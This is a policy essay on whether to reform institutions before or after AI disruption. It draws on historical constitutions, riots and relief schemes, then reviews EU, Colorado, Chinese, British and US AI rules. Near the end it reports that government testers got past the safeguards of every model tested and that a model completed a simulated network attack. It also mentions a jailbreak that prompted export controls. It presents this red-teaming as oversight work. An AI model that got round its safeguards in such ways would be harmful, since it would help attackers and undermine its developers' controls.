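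In France in 1789, radical deputies insisted on roll-call votes, which let them circulate the names of their opponents in Paris. Many deputies then voted against their convictions out of fear. Elster thinks this fear did much to defeat proposals for a second chamber and an absolute royal veto, so the constitution of 1791 had few means of restraining a majority. In 1958 the prospect of a military rebellion helped Charles de Gaulle impose the constitution that France still has.

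Democracies sometimes reform without a crisis. Sweden adopted a new constitution in 1974 after two commissions had worked on it for almost two decades. People can also behave generously in a crisis. When communism fell in Czechoslovakia, Václav Havel's movement could have chosen an electoral system that would have let it sweep the first free election, but it chose proportional representation so that every major political current, including the Communists, would have seats.

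Elster recommends procedures that would make constitution-makers more likely to behave well. A specially elected assembly should write the constitution, because an ordinary legislature tends to increase its own power. The assembly should meet away from large cities, work partly in private and partly in public, and have a deadline. If the country can wait, having the constitution take effect later would also put its drafters partly behind a veil of ignorance about how it would affect them. A country could agree on these procedures long before it needed a new constitution.

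Elster argues from examples, which cannot show whether constitutions written in bad times turn out worse. In *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007) collected data on 792 constitutions, covering every independent state except Britain from 1789 to 2006. The average constitution lasted 17 years. Half had ended by age 18, and only 19% were expected to last 50 years. Their later book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, gives a median lifespan of 19 years.

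Wars, coups and changes of regime made it more likely that a country would replace its constitution, but more than half of constitutions survived even shocks of this size. Some features of their design made survival more likely:

- **Ease of amendment.** Elkins and colleagues estimated how often each constitution's procedures would lead to amendments if all else were equal. A constitution that was easier to amend than most had a 70% chance of reaching 50, against 13% for one that was harder than most. (The comparison is between constitutions one standard deviation above and below the average.)
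- **Judicial review.** Constitutions lasted longer where a court could review laws against them, perhaps because judges can adapt an old text to new conditions.
- **Public approval.** Ratification by a referendum or an elected convention helped in democracies but not in dictatorships.

The researchers expected long, detailed constitutions to fail sooner because detail goes out of date. They found that longer ones lasted slightly longer, and *The Endurance of National Constitutions* lists specificity among the features that help constitutions last. This is some evidence that detailed rules don't always age badly, though length is a crude measure of detail.

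The figures also give Elster's paradox little support. Elkins and colleagues found weak evidence that constitutions written while a country was becoming more democratic lasted longer than others, and such periods are seldom calm. But lasting longer doesn't prove that a constitution is better. Presidents in Brazil, Argentina and Colombia kept their countries' constitutions in force by amending them to remove the term limits that stood in their way. A constitution flexible enough to adapt to AI can also be changed to suit a leader who wants to stay in office. A rigid one, like that of the United States, makes both waiting and an early mistake more harmful.

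### Is AI a critical juncture?

Historians and political scientists use the term "critical juncture" for a short period in which institutions can change widely. In *The Study of Critical Junctures* (2007), Giovanni Capoccia and R. Daniel Kelemen define it as a period when leaders' choices are much more likely than usual to have lasting effects. The period has to be short compared with those effects. It can end without change, because leaders may have a real chance to reform and turn it down. To study a juncture properly, researchers have to work out which options were open and why leaders rejected most of them.

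Nagar and Eaves (2026), in *Will AI Produce the Next Great Divergence?*, apply the idea to AI. They follow Acemoglu and Robinson, who emphasise how a shock can magnify small existing differences. The Black Death killed 30 to 50 percent of Europe's people in the fourteenth century and made labour scarce. In western Europe, workers used their stronger position to demand better pay, and feudalism weakened. Lords in the east, who had slightly more power to begin with, held wages down, and serfdom grew stronger.

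Nagar and Eaves expect AI to make countries diverge in a similar way. It affects many industries differently and advances faster than the law. The United States and China together have more than 80% of the world's AI supercomputing performance, while 2.2 billion people lack internet access. Governments also disagree about what AI will bring. In 2020 nearly all accepted that COVID-19 was an infectious disease, but today some see AI mainly as a route to growth and others as a possible source of catastrophe. Nagar and Eaves expect institutions to diverge more the faster AI advances and the fewer countries control it.

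Deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or videos, give a small example of how old rules can decide a new question by default. A 2024 study found that American social media platforms removed deepfakes reported as copyright infringement but left up those reported as privacy violations. US law gave the platforms a clear duty in the copyright cases. By doing nothing, the legislature left copyright holders better protected than the victims of fake images, though nobody had chosen that result.

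Nagar and Eaves go too far when they write that AI "will certainly" be a critical juncture, a short period in which leaders' choices matter much more than usual. If AI's effects spread over forty years, there may instead be several smaller opportunities for reform, and a country that missed one could use the next. Nagar and Eaves also expect less divergence between countries if AI advances slowly and spreads widely, because governments would have time to copy what worked elsewhere. The case for hurrying is therefore strongest if AI advances quickly and a few countries or companies control it.

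### Three reforms that had drafts

Drafting reforms before a crisis seems to make the eventual reform more orderly only under some conditions. The evidence comes from three cases where drafts existed: presidential succession in the United States, how Congress would continue after an attack, and Chile's constitution.

Before 1967, the US constitution provided no way to fill a vacancy in the vice-presidency and did not say who could decide that a president was unable to serve. President Garfield lay incapacitated for 79 days after a gunman shot him in 1881, and a stroke disabled President Wilson in 1919, but neither crisis led to an amendment. After President Eisenhower's heart attack in 1955, his attorney general proposed one, and senators held hearings on competing versions, including in June 1963.

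That November an assassin killed President Kennedy. Lyndon Johnson became president with no vice-president, and the next two people in line were 71 and 86 years old. Senator Birch Bayh introduced an amendment within three weeks. In January 1964 the American Bar Association brought together lawyers who had backed different versions, and they agreed on a compromise. The Senate approved the text 65 to 0 that September, Congress sent a revised version to the states in July 1965, and enough states had ratified it by February 1967. Less than seven years later, Spiro Agnew resigned and Gerald Ford became vice-president under the amendment. Ford then became president under it when Richard Nixon resigned.

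Earlier drafting helped because years of argument had shown exactly where the experts disagreed, so they could settle their differences in weeks. The crisis mattered too, since the drafts had stalled until Kennedy's death. It also helped that neither party could guess which of them would benefit from the new rules. The process still took more than three years, which shows that a reform can start with a crisis without being rushed.

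The attacks of September 2001 drew attention to another gap. One of the hijacked planes may have been heading for the Capitol. Most states let their governors appoint temporary senators, but the constitution requires elections to fill vacant seats in the House of Representatives. An attack that killed most of its members could leave the House unable to work for months, just when the country needed emergency laws.

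In 1954, 1955 and 1960 the Senate, worried about nuclear war, approved constitutional amendments that would have let governors appoint temporary House members, but the House never agreed. Representative Brian Baird proposed a new version soon after the 2001 attacks, and in 2003 a commission of former officials and scholars recommended an amendment. The House rejected Baird's approach 353 to 63 in 2004. Many members objected that nobody had ever sat in the House without winning an election.

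Congress settled for weaker measures in 2005. A House rule lets far fewer members conduct business after a catastrophe, and a statute requires states to hold special elections within 49 days once the Speaker announces more than 100 vacancies. In 2024 a bipartisan group proposed an amendment under which members would name possible successors in advance, but by December 2026 Congress had sent no such amendment to the states. After a mass killing of members, a few survivors could therefore make the nation's laws for seven weeks, and opponents could challenge their authority in court.

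The amendment was not adopted, despite good drafts and a frightening attack. The attack had killed no members of Congress, so the danger stayed hypothetical. Those whose votes the amendment needed also disliked how it would change their own institution. Plans for an AI-disrupted election could meet the same resistance, because legislators would have to decide in advance how someone might hold office without a normal vote.

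Chile also had a draft. In March 2018, days before leaving office, President Michelle Bachelet sent Congress a proposed constitution based on meetings that more than 200,000 people had attended, but Congress did not take it up. In October 2019 a rise in metro fares set off huge protests and riots, in which about 30 people died. Within a month most parties had agreed to hold a referendum on replacing the existing constitution, which dated from Augusto Pinochet's dictatorship. A year later 78% of voters chose to replace it.

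The convention that Chileans elected in 2021 had a large majority of independents and left-wing members, and it wrote a new text instead of working from Bachelet's. Its draft had 388 articles, and 62% of voters rejected it in September 2022. For the next attempt, Congress appointed 24 experts, who agreed on a draft across party lines. But the right won control of the elected council that decided the final text, and the council changed the draft to suit its views. In December 2023, about 56% of voters rejected that version too.

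Each elected body had a text it could have used, so a lack of drafting did not cause these failures. Each also had enough votes to ignore its opponents. Elster describes the same contrast in Spain, where a narrow majority imposed its principles on everyone else in 1931, while in 1978 the parties traded concessions and reached wide agreement. Drafting in advance seems to help most when people disagree about details, as they did over presidential succession, and much less when they disagree about who should have power, because whoever wins the next election can discard the draft.

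Chile's attempts were still fairly orderly by the signs used here. The worst violence came before the constitutional process began, each stage followed rules that Congress had approved, and the losers accepted both results. Chile kept its old constitution but made it easier to amend. In August 2022, while voters were considering the first draft, Congress lowered the majority needed for amendments to four-sevenths of each chamber. If the pattern Elkins and colleagues found holds, that small and little-noticed change has improved the old constitution's chances of lasting.

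## Did earlier reform prevent disorder in past economic upheavals?

If advocates of early action are right, a country with working reforms in place should get through an economic shock with less disorder than one without them. Nobody can test this on AI yet, but economists and political scientists have tested parts of it on older shocks. They mostly compare counties, parishes or provinces within one country, and mostly count riots and similar disturbances. Unrest is only one sign of disorder, but it was recorded far better in the past than improvised lawmaking was.

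### Relief that existed before the shock

From 1601, every English parish had to tax property to support its poor, and the destitute had a legal right to help. Parliament passed this Old Poor Law long before the first factories, partly to keep order. In the 1780s England spent about 7.5 times as much per person on relief as France did. By 1803 relief cost about 1.7% of GDP, or roughly 9% of the income of the poorer half of households.

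In *What Did the Old Poor Law Really Accomplish?*, Greif and Iyigun (2013) measured the money available for relief in 39 counties at six dates between 1685 and 1815, and counted the food riots in the years after each date. An average county had 0.78 food riots a year. Counties that raised about £0.29 more per person (one standard deviation) had roughly 0.4 fewer, or about half as many, after accounting for region, population, wealth and earlier riots. More relief didn't make riots less frequent in the counties where they broke out, so it seems to have worked by keeping some counties free of food riots altogether.

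The evidence for this result has weaknesses. For most dates, the records show the total tax a county raised for local purposes, only part of which went to the poor. When Greif and Iyigun allow for changes that affected every county in a given period, the effect over the whole span to 1830 cannot be distinguished from zero. If they leave out the years after 1815, they again find an effect, of nearly 60%. Relief also did not prevent protests over land and enclosure (the fencing-off of common land), which were more frequent where relief was higher. But parishes tended to spend more after bad harvests and riots, which would make relief look less effective than it was.

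After 1815, counties with more relief had more food riots. Greif and Iyigun think that by then relief was encouraging population growth, which pushed down wages, and that the authorities had stopped using relief to keep order. Poverty may instead have increased both relief and riots. Either way, the law had changed little but no longer had the same effect, which is an example of institutional drift.

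India provides a test in a modern democracy. In 2005 its parliament guaranteed every rural household 100 days of paid work a year at the minimum wage. Fetzer's *Non-Technical Summary* of his research compares how rainfall affected violence in each district before and after the scheme began. Before the scheme, a poor monsoon lowered farm output and wages, and armed groups found it easier to win support. Afterwards, the link between rainfall and conflict disappeared.

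The scheme seems to have worked as insurance. Each 1% fall in monsoon rain raised participation by about 0.46%, so help grew when people needed it, without anyone declaring an emergency. Farm wages also stopped falling in dry years, which protected people who never joined. The scheme was expensive, costing close to 0.5% of India's GDP in 2012–13 according to Klonner and Oldiges. It employed nearly a quarter of rural households the following year.

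Violence did not end. The conflict with Maoist rebels, the focus of Fetzer's study, caused 5,235 casualties between 2007 and 2013, according to SabrangIndia, an Indian news site. The guarantee came almost four decades after the insurgency began, but it was already running before each failed monsoon, which seems to be the timing that mattered.

A failed monsoon is also easier to insure against than a lasting loss of work, because the rain usually returns. If AI permanently reduced demand for some kinds of labour, a similar scheme would have to pay out every year, perhaps while income-tax revenue was falling.

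### Threshing machines and the riots of 1830

England still had poor relief when it experienced the largest wave of unrest in its history. Farm labourers could earn up to half of their winter income from threshing, which meant beating grain loose from its husks by hand. A horse-driven machine let each worker thresh about five times as much. Beginning in Kent in August 1830, labourers and village craftsmen broke machines, burned barns and attacked officials in the name of an imaginary leader, Captain Swing. There were more than 3,000 incidents across 45 counties.

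In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) tested whether the machines caused the riots. They located machines using farming surveys and advertisements in 60 regional newspapers, then compared those locations with where riots occurred across 9,674 parishes. The chance of a riot was 13.6% in parishes with no recorded machine and 26.1% in parishes with one or more.

This comparison could be misleading because farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble. Caprettini and Voth therefore compared parishes with different soils. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, which English farmers preferred to grow on light soil rather than heavy clay. Parishes with lighter soil had more machines and more riots in 1830, but they had no more unrest than other parishes before the machines spread. This is good evidence that the machines helped cause the riots.

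The size of the effect is much less certain. In the direct comparison, each recorded machine is associated with about 0.35 to 0.39 more riots, while the soil method puts the figure at 6.4 to 6.6. The larger estimate is hard to believe. The average parish had 0.06 recorded machines and 0.31 riots from all causes. At 6.5 riots per machine, the machines alone would account for about 0.4 riots, which is more than the total.

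Machines led to less unrest where workers had other ways to make a living. In the half of parishes nearer to a manufacturing centre, the link between machines and riots was only a third as strong as in the more distant half. It was also weaker where landowners had enclosed less of the common land, on which labourers could keep a cow or a few sheep. Caprettini and Voth call these results suggestive, because the soil method was too weak to use on the smaller groups. They also did not test a policy, since the manufacturing towns had not grown as a result of efforts to prevent unrest. Still, the results suggest that retraining, help with moving and other sources of income could make a new technology less likely to cause unrest.

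AI could make it harder for displaced workers to find other work. A thresher in 1830 could walk to a town where mills were hiring, but an office worker who loses a job to AI might find that it has also reduced hiring in every nearby city and most related occupations.

Many things besides machines raised the risk of unrest in 1830, including a poor harvest and news of revolutions in France and Belgium. Voth told the American Economic Association that the riots were like a wildfire. Someone will always throw a match, he argued, so the question is why the forest was dry. Poor relief, which had been under growing strain for years, did not prevent the riots, though nobody can say how much worse they would have been without it.

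### Was the Reform Act of 1832 early or late?

The riots also affected national politics. The rules for electing the House of Commons had hardly changed in almost two centuries. At most 3% of English people could vote, and large industrial cities such as Manchester and Birmingham had no members of their own. In November 1830, at the height of the riots, the Whig party took office under Earl Grey and prepared a bill to give these cities seats and extend the vote to more property holders.

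The bill nearly failed several times. In March 1831 the Commons approved it by 302 votes to 301. Grey called an election, which became a kind of referendum on reform, and won a solid majority. The House of Lords rejected the bill that autumn, and riots broke out in Nottingham, Derby and Bristol. When Grey resigned in May 1832, more unrest followed, until the king promised to appoint enough new lords to pass the bill. The bill's opponents gave way, and it became law in June.

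Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution*, examined whether fear of the Swing riots led English voters to support reform. For each of 244 constituencies, they counted the riots within 10 kilometres and the seats won in 1831 by Whigs and Radicals, who supported reform. After accounting for how each constituency had voted in 1830, before most of the riots, they found that reformers did better where there had been more riots nearby. This could explain about half of the reformers' national gain. Nearby riots did not predict the 1830 results, which suggests that the rioters had not simply chosen places that already favoured reform.

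The riots had spread along the roads from Kent, so Aidt and Franck also used each constituency's travel time from the first riots to isolate the effect of the riots. Together with a method that matched similar constituencies, this gave estimates two to five times as large. Saiegh (2024) argues in *Reassessing the Link between Revolutionary Threats and Democratization* that the estimates differed because the method ignored how the effect of riots varied, so the larger estimates are doubtful.

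Reform had causes besides fear. Whig leaders had favoured a moderate version for years, partly because they expected the new voters to support them. In *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, Aidt and Franck study the one-vote victory in March 1831 and find that peaceful campaigning and mass support also played an important role. Aidt, Leon and colleagues report in *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* that credible threats of revolution also led to reform elsewhere in nineteenth-century Europe and in Africa.

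These studies fit Acemoglu and Robinson's theory that elites share power when they fear revolt. But they test whether unrest leads to reform, while the case for early action requires evidence that reform prevents unrest. The 1832 Act roughly doubled the electorate, to between 4% and 6% of the population, but the farm labourers who had rioted did not get the vote. A special commission had sentenced 252 people to death, and in 1834 Parliament replaced the Old Poor Law with a harsher system. Working men still without the vote later formed the Chartist movement to demand it, and soldiers killed about 20 of the movement's supporters at Newport in Wales in 1839.

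The Act was late by most standards. Prime Minister William Pitt had tried to take seats away from decayed boroughs in 1785, so politicians had known about the problem for at least 45 years. The Act was early only in the sense that it came before a revolution that many people feared, and that revolution never happened. Late reform therefore does not always end in breakdown. Britain made the change through an election and an Act of Parliament, though there were riots and reform at one point had a majority of only one vote. A government that took 1832 as a reason to delay reform would be relying on similar luck.

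### When reform sets off unrest

Reform can also cause the disorder it is supposed to prevent. In *The Old Regime and the Revolution* (1856), the French writer Alexis de Tocqueville claimed that a bad government is usually in most danger when it begins to reform. He argued that people endure a hardship patiently while it seems inevitable but find it intolerable once they can imagine escaping it. He pointed out that the French Revolution was strongest around Paris, where conditions had improved most.

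In 1856 Tsar Alexander II told Moscow's nobles that the government should abolish serfdom before the serfs rose up and abolished it themselves. Serfs could not leave the estates where they lived, and they owed the owner labour or payment. In 1861 the tsar freed more than 20 million of them, largely to prevent a revolt.

In *Does Reform Prevent Rebellion?*, Finkel, Gehlbach and Olsen (2015) classified 3,615 peasant disturbances in 45 provinces between 1851 and 1871, using a chronicle that Soviet historians had compiled from the archives. Almost half of Russia's peasants lived on land that belonged to the state or the royal family, and the 1861 reform did not directly affect them. Comparing them with the serfs gives some idea of how much unrest there would have been among the serfs without the reform. The table shows how the yearly rate of disturbances changed from its 1851–60 level.

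| Type of disturbance | Peasants | 1861–62 | 1863–71 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing to work, pay or accept terms | Serfs and former serfs | +720% | −21% |
| | State and royal peasants | −39% (uncertain) | +81% |
| Theft and violence | Serfs and former serfs | +315% | −28% |
| | State and royal peasants | −44% (uncertain) | +2% (uncertain) |

The 720% rise meant about eight more refusals per province each year. The later 81% rise among state and royal peasants meant only one extra refusal per province every 11 years, because these peasants so rarely caused trouble. Officials reported on peasants more often around the time of the reform, which could have inflated the figures, but Finkel and colleagues found the same pattern when they used only the archive of the political police's records.

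Most of the new disturbances over emancipation were about its terms. Many peasants had expected free land, but they had to buy it, usually through payments to the state over 49 years, and only if the landowner agreed to sell. Landowners also drafted the charters that set out how much land each village could use and what it owed. At the start of 1863, peasants had not signed about half of the 73,195 charters in force. The government left the drafting to landowners because it had few surveyors, no national land register and little knowledge of what happened on private estates.

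Finkel and Gehlbach model this problem in *The Tocqueville Paradox*. In their model, people judge a reform by comparing what they receive with what the government promised. If the government relies on local officials or landowners who benefit from the old system, they will deliver less than it promised, and people will feel cheated. Promising more gets more reform done but also makes rebellion more likely. In *Reform and Rebellion in Weak States*, they report that unrest also rose among the intended beneficiaries when revolutionary France abolished feudalism and when the Ottoman Empire stopped selling the right to collect taxes.

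The Russian case is much stronger evidence against promising more than a state can deliver than against acting early. Emancipation came after decades of peasant violence and a lost war, so it was not especially early. Disturbances fell back within two years, and a revolt from below might have been far worse. But the bad terms had lasting effects, and the government agreed to cancel the remaining payments only during the revolution of 1905.

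A government could make the same mistake with AI. It might promise an income to everyone who loses a job to AI, but leave employers to certify why each job disappeared. Employers who had to help pay for the scheme would have a reason to blame the job losses on something else, and workers who had counted on the money might be angrier than if nobody had promised it.

### Wider participation without more capacity

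The American political scientist Samuel Huntington gave a more general account of why change leads to disorder. In *Political Order in Changing Societies* (1968), he argued that violence and instability follow when more people take part in politics faster than political institutions develop. He summarised the argument in three ratios:

- social mobilisation ÷ economic development = social frustration
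- social frustration ÷ opportunities for mobility = political participation
- political participation ÷ political institutionalisation = political instability

Mobilisation means changes, such as schooling, newspapers and city life, that lead people to want more. If the economy doesn't keep up, they become frustrated. Those who can't improve their lives by moving or changing jobs turn to politics. If parties, legislatures and courts can't deal with their demands, people strike or riot, and the army may step in. Huntington stated this argument as ratios, but he had no scale for measuring their terms. The second ratio fits the finding that threshing machines caused less unrest near manufacturing towns.

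Huntington accepted that reform could either replace revolution or hasten it. He expected reform to calm peasants more easily than urban intellectuals, because peasants mostly want specific things, such as land. Russia's former serfs wanted land, but emancipation made them more rebellious for two years.

The main implication for AI policy is that it would be safer to hire staff and decide how public views will affect decisions before inviting more people to take part. Suppose a ministry can properly consider 2,000 public submissions a month. It opens an online portal, people use AI to write to it, and 10,000 arrive each month. After a year, 96,000 submissions are waiting. More people have taken part, but most have not had their views properly considered, and they may trust the government less than before. The same could happen if a state made it easier to put laws on the ballot without adding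 staff to check signatures and explain the proposals.

Huntington's argument allows participation to expand before institutions are perfect. The 1832 Act roughly doubled the number of voters, but they were electing a Parliament that already worked, and the Act also set up a register of voters to manage the larger electorate. The argument is easy to abuse, because a ruler can always say that the country isn't ready for more democracy. It is also hard to test, because unless researchers measure the strength of institutions separately from disorder, they can take any riot as proof that institutions were too weak.

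### How well do these cases apply to AI?

There are only a handful of historical cases, and most are famous because something went wrong. In *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, Liu (2026) argues that the greatest danger of embodied AI (AI that acts through a physical machine, such as a warehouse robot) is that governments will be slow to notice and respond to its effects. He uses late Tsarist Russia and Germany's Weimar Republic to show how economic upheaval can destabilise a country with weak institutions. He cautions that he chose these examples because they show this clearly, and he calls them "illustrative rather than predictive".

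A fair sample would include upheavals that passed quietly. The share of American workers in farming fell from about 40% in 1900 to about 2% in 2000 without anything like the Swing riots. Studies that compare places within a country partly avoid this selection bias because they include places without unrest. In the threshing-machine study, 86% of parishes had no riot. But economists chose to study England in 1830 because there were riots in so many parishes.

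The Weimar case is also harder to reconcile with the argument for early action than Liu's brief account suggests. Germany introduced national unemployment insurance in 1927, but its designers planned for far fewer claims than the slump would bring. Unemployment rose from just under 1.3 million in the summer of 1929 to more than 6 million by early 1932. In March 1930 the governing coalition collapsed in a dispute over how to pay for the insurance, and later governments relied increasingly on emergency decrees. Germany had the right kind of institution in time, but it was too small, and the parties had not agreed who would pay if costs rose.

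AI may also spread much faster than the technologies in these studies. When Andrew Meikle invented his threshing machine in 1786, 44 years before the riots, the Old Poor Law had already been in force for nearly two centuries. A scheme set up only two years before a shock might work less smoothly.

AI's effects may also be harder to see. A labourer in 1830 knew which machine had taken his winter work and where to find it. Liu expects robots to take over some of a worker's tasks before they replace the whole job, so wages and hours could fall while employment figures hardly change. Workers might have no obvious moment to protest, but officials might also not know that anyone needed help.

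Finally, India is the only main case in which nearly all adults could vote. Voters who can remove a government have less need to riot. A democracy can also become disorderly in ways that riot counts don't measure, for example if angry voters elect a leader who ignores the courts.

### Which early reforms have the best record?

The historical evidence is strongest for income support that people can claim as a right and that expands automatically when work disappears. England's relief and India's job guarantee both had funding and local officials to run them. The evidence that such support reduced unrest is fairly good for India and weaker for England. Preparing for AI disruption in the same way would mean having benefit rules, payment systems and trained staff ready before large numbers of people needed them.

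Some evidence supports helping workers move to other jobs, but it comes from workers who happened to live near towns, not from a tested programme. The evidence for early political reform is weaker. Britain's 1832 reform came late and was still just enough, and no study here compares Britain with a country that extended the vote in calmer times.

Big promises do badly when the people the government relies on to carry them out would lose by doing so. A government with little capacity may therefore do better to start with a small scheme it can run well and then expand it.

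Early schemes also need upkeep. English relief stopped preventing riots as conditions changed, and Germany's insurance could not cope with mass unemployment. Fetzer told SabrangIndia he was worried about India's guarantee "being hollowed out". A government that sets up income support before AI disrupts work will have to keep paying for it and updating it through years when few people seem to need it.

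## What has happened when governments acted early or late on AI?

AI policy itself now provides some evidence on timing. The European Union, Colorado and China wrote detailed rules early. Britain built expertise before it wrote rules. The US federal government mostly waited until 2026 and then intervened at short notice. Nearly all these measures govern AI products and companies, so they are better evidence about timing in general than about reforming courts, elections or taxes.

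| Response | Date | What its designers assumed about AI | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force from August 2024 | The danger depends mainly on what people use a system for | Partly applies; duties for high-risk uses start in 2027 and 2028 |
| Colorado AI Act | Signed in May 2024 | Companies can foresee and prevent discrimination by a system | Never took effect; a narrower law starts on 1 January 2027 |
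| China's synthetic-media rules | Issued in November 2022 | The main problem is convincing fakes | Still apply, alongside later rules |
| Britain's AI Security Institute | Founded in November 2023 | Nobody knows what models will be able to do, so someone must test them | Tests leading models, with the companies' consent |
| US executive action | From June 2026 | Companies will cooperate when asked | A secret framework and a voluntary accord |
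| Bills in Congress | Late 2026 | A regulator can spot dangerous models before release | None is law |

### Europe postpones its main duties

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, when a typical AI system did one job, such as ranking job applicants. The draft therefore sorted systems by use. It banned a few uses and placed heavy duties on "high-risk" ones, including those in hiring, education, credit and policing. ChatGPT, which people could use for almost anything, came out in November 2022. The EU "scrambled" to make the draft cover such models, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a US think tank. The final Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose models.

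The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk AI systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the technical standards were not ready. The Act states its requirements broadly, for example that a system must be suitably accurate and robust, so companies need standards to know how to meet them. The Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies to finish by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* attributes the delay partly to the wish to have standards and guidelines in place first.

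The Commission proposed the change in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus package (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). The change came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline. Stand-alone high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027, and those built into products until 2 August 2028.

CFG had expected the Act to be hard to amend, but the EU amended it in about eight months. This is evidence against the fear that early rules get locked in, but only for deadlines, because the Omnibus did not change the Act's basic design. Moving a date is also easier than agreeing on a different rule. The late change also rewarded the wrong behaviour, because employers that had prepared for August 2026 had spent money sooner than they needed to, while those that gambled on a delay had not.

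The Omnibus also tightened some rules, and National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies not to treat it as a broad pause. The Omnibus gave the Commission's AI Office a larger role in enforcement, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). It also banned AI systems that generate images of child sexual abuse, or intimate images of people without their explicit consent, from 2 December 2026, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Neither was on the Act's original list of banned practices.

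The duties on general-purpose models took effect on schedule, even though drafters had added them late and in a hurry. Developers have had to document their models since August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine them or order a model off the market. One difference from the high-risk rules is that the Commission had published a code of practice for general-purpose models in July 2025, so developers had guidance to follow. Nobody had finished the practical instructions for the high-risk rules, although those rules nominally had years more preparation.

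### Colorado's law never takes effect

Colorado's AI Act covered AI used in important decisions about jobs, health care, education and housing. Developers and the organisations using their systems had a duty of care to avoid discrimination. Ropes & Gray (2026), a law firm, explains that organisations using the systems also had to run risk-management programmes, assess the systems' impact and report discrimination to the state's attorney general. Governor Jared Polis signed the act despite "reservations", according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) by EPIC, a group that campaigns for privacy.

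Legislators tried and failed to amend the act in 2025, then moved its start from February to June 2026. A federal lawsuit challenged it, and the attorney general said he would not enforce it that summer, as the law firm Lowenstein Sandler reported. On 14 May 2026, less than seven weeks before the new start date, Polis signed a replacement. It covers automated tools that "materially influence" an important decision and focuses on transparency, record-keeping and consumers' rights. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that a legal challenge by the AI company x.AI could delay the new law too.

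The act's sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, told CBS News (2026) that it had been "pretty aggressive" and that he was maybe "a little bit ahead of my time". The law firm Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the repeal to worries about overregulation, which also lay behind the Trump administration's campaign against state AI laws and the EU's delay. A bipartisan committee then recommended the changes. Advances in AI do not seem to have caused the repeal.

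Colorado repealed its act before it could become "sticky" in the way Dickinson and Frazier describe, so a long gap between passing a law and applying it may offer some protection against lock-in. But during that gap the act did nothing for the people it was meant to help, such as a Coloradan whom a biased system turned down for an apartment in 2025. The original act may have made its narrower replacement easier to write, but legislators might also have reached the narrower law sooner if they had started with it.

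### China revises within months

On 25 November 2022, Chinese regulators issued rules on "deep synthesis", meaning technology that generates or alters text, images, sound or video. Providers had to label realistic fakes, check users' identities and register certain algorithms with the government. ChatGPT appeared five days later. The rules covered generated text, but their drafters were thinking mostly of deepfakes and said little about how to train a general-purpose chatbot.

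The regulators published draft rules on generative AI in April 2023 and softened them before the final version took effect that August, less than nine months after ChatGPT's release. The draft would have required companies to guarantee that their training data was true and accurate, which no developer of a large model could do. Under the final rules, companies must take effective steps to improve the data, and systems they don't offer to the public are exempt.

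China's 2022 rules did not hinder the later ones. Both sets use a register that China had created earlier in 2022 for algorithms that recommend content, so officials and companies already knew how it worked. Since September 2025, China has also built on the 2022 labels by requiring providers to label AI-generated content more widely, visibly and in the file's metadata.

China's experience is the best example so far of regulating early and revising often, but a democracy could copy little of the method. Chinese agencies issued binding rules without a vote in a legislature, and companies had few ways to challenge them. The rules also require generated content to uphold "core socialist values", so regulating quickly also meant extending censorship quickly. A democracy could copy the register, a simple tool that officials kept using as the rules around it changed.

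### Britain learns to test models

Britain put its early AI funding into staff. In April 2023 the government announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI, and that November it turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. Ministers set up the institute without a statute, so it needs companies' consent to test a model before release and cannot order a company to hold one back.

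By December 2025, when the institute published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, it had tested more than 30 advanced models. The models completed about half of its apprentice-level hacking tasks in 2025, up from about a tenth in early 2024. Its experts found a way around the safeguards of every system they tested, though some safeguards had become much stronger. They needed 10 minutes to find an attack on one model, but more than seven hours to find a similar attack on a model released six months later.

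In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was so good at hacking that the company would give it only to selected organisations. The institute published its own test results within a week. Mythos was the first model to complete the institute's simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The simulation had no defenders watching the network, so a real attack would be harder. But ministers could check the company's claim against a public body's evidence, which few other governments could have done.

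Nobody in 2023 knew what models would be able to do in 2026, but the institute's staff could write new tests as models improved. But its record has been smooth partly because it is weak. Companies have little reason to fight an office that places no burden on them, and its test results protect people only if someone acts on them.

### The United States waits, then improvises

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, although Congress had no federal law to replace them. Seventeen Republican governors objected, and on 1 July the Senate voted almost unanimously to remove the ban.

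That September, California enacted a law requiring the largest developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Before it passed, Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that it left out the liability rules that had made the vetoed SB 1047 so controversial. A year's delay had produced a version that could become law. The law is still new, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that how California implements it will affect AI governance well beyond the state.

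Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that federal officials spent months dismissing AI's risks to national security but changed their minds after the Mythos announcement. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework, under which companies would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that nothing in the section on this framework authorised a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

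Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls, which restrict foreign access to sensitive American technology, to Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable. Fable was a version with extra safeguards that Anthropic had released to the public three days before. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, described the measure as a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using Fable. The controls forced Anthropic to withdraw both models. *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, in the AI newsletter Transformer, reported that the apparent cause was a warning from Amazon about a jailbreak, a way round a model's safeguards. The decision was not based on a formal test or agreed threshold. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July.

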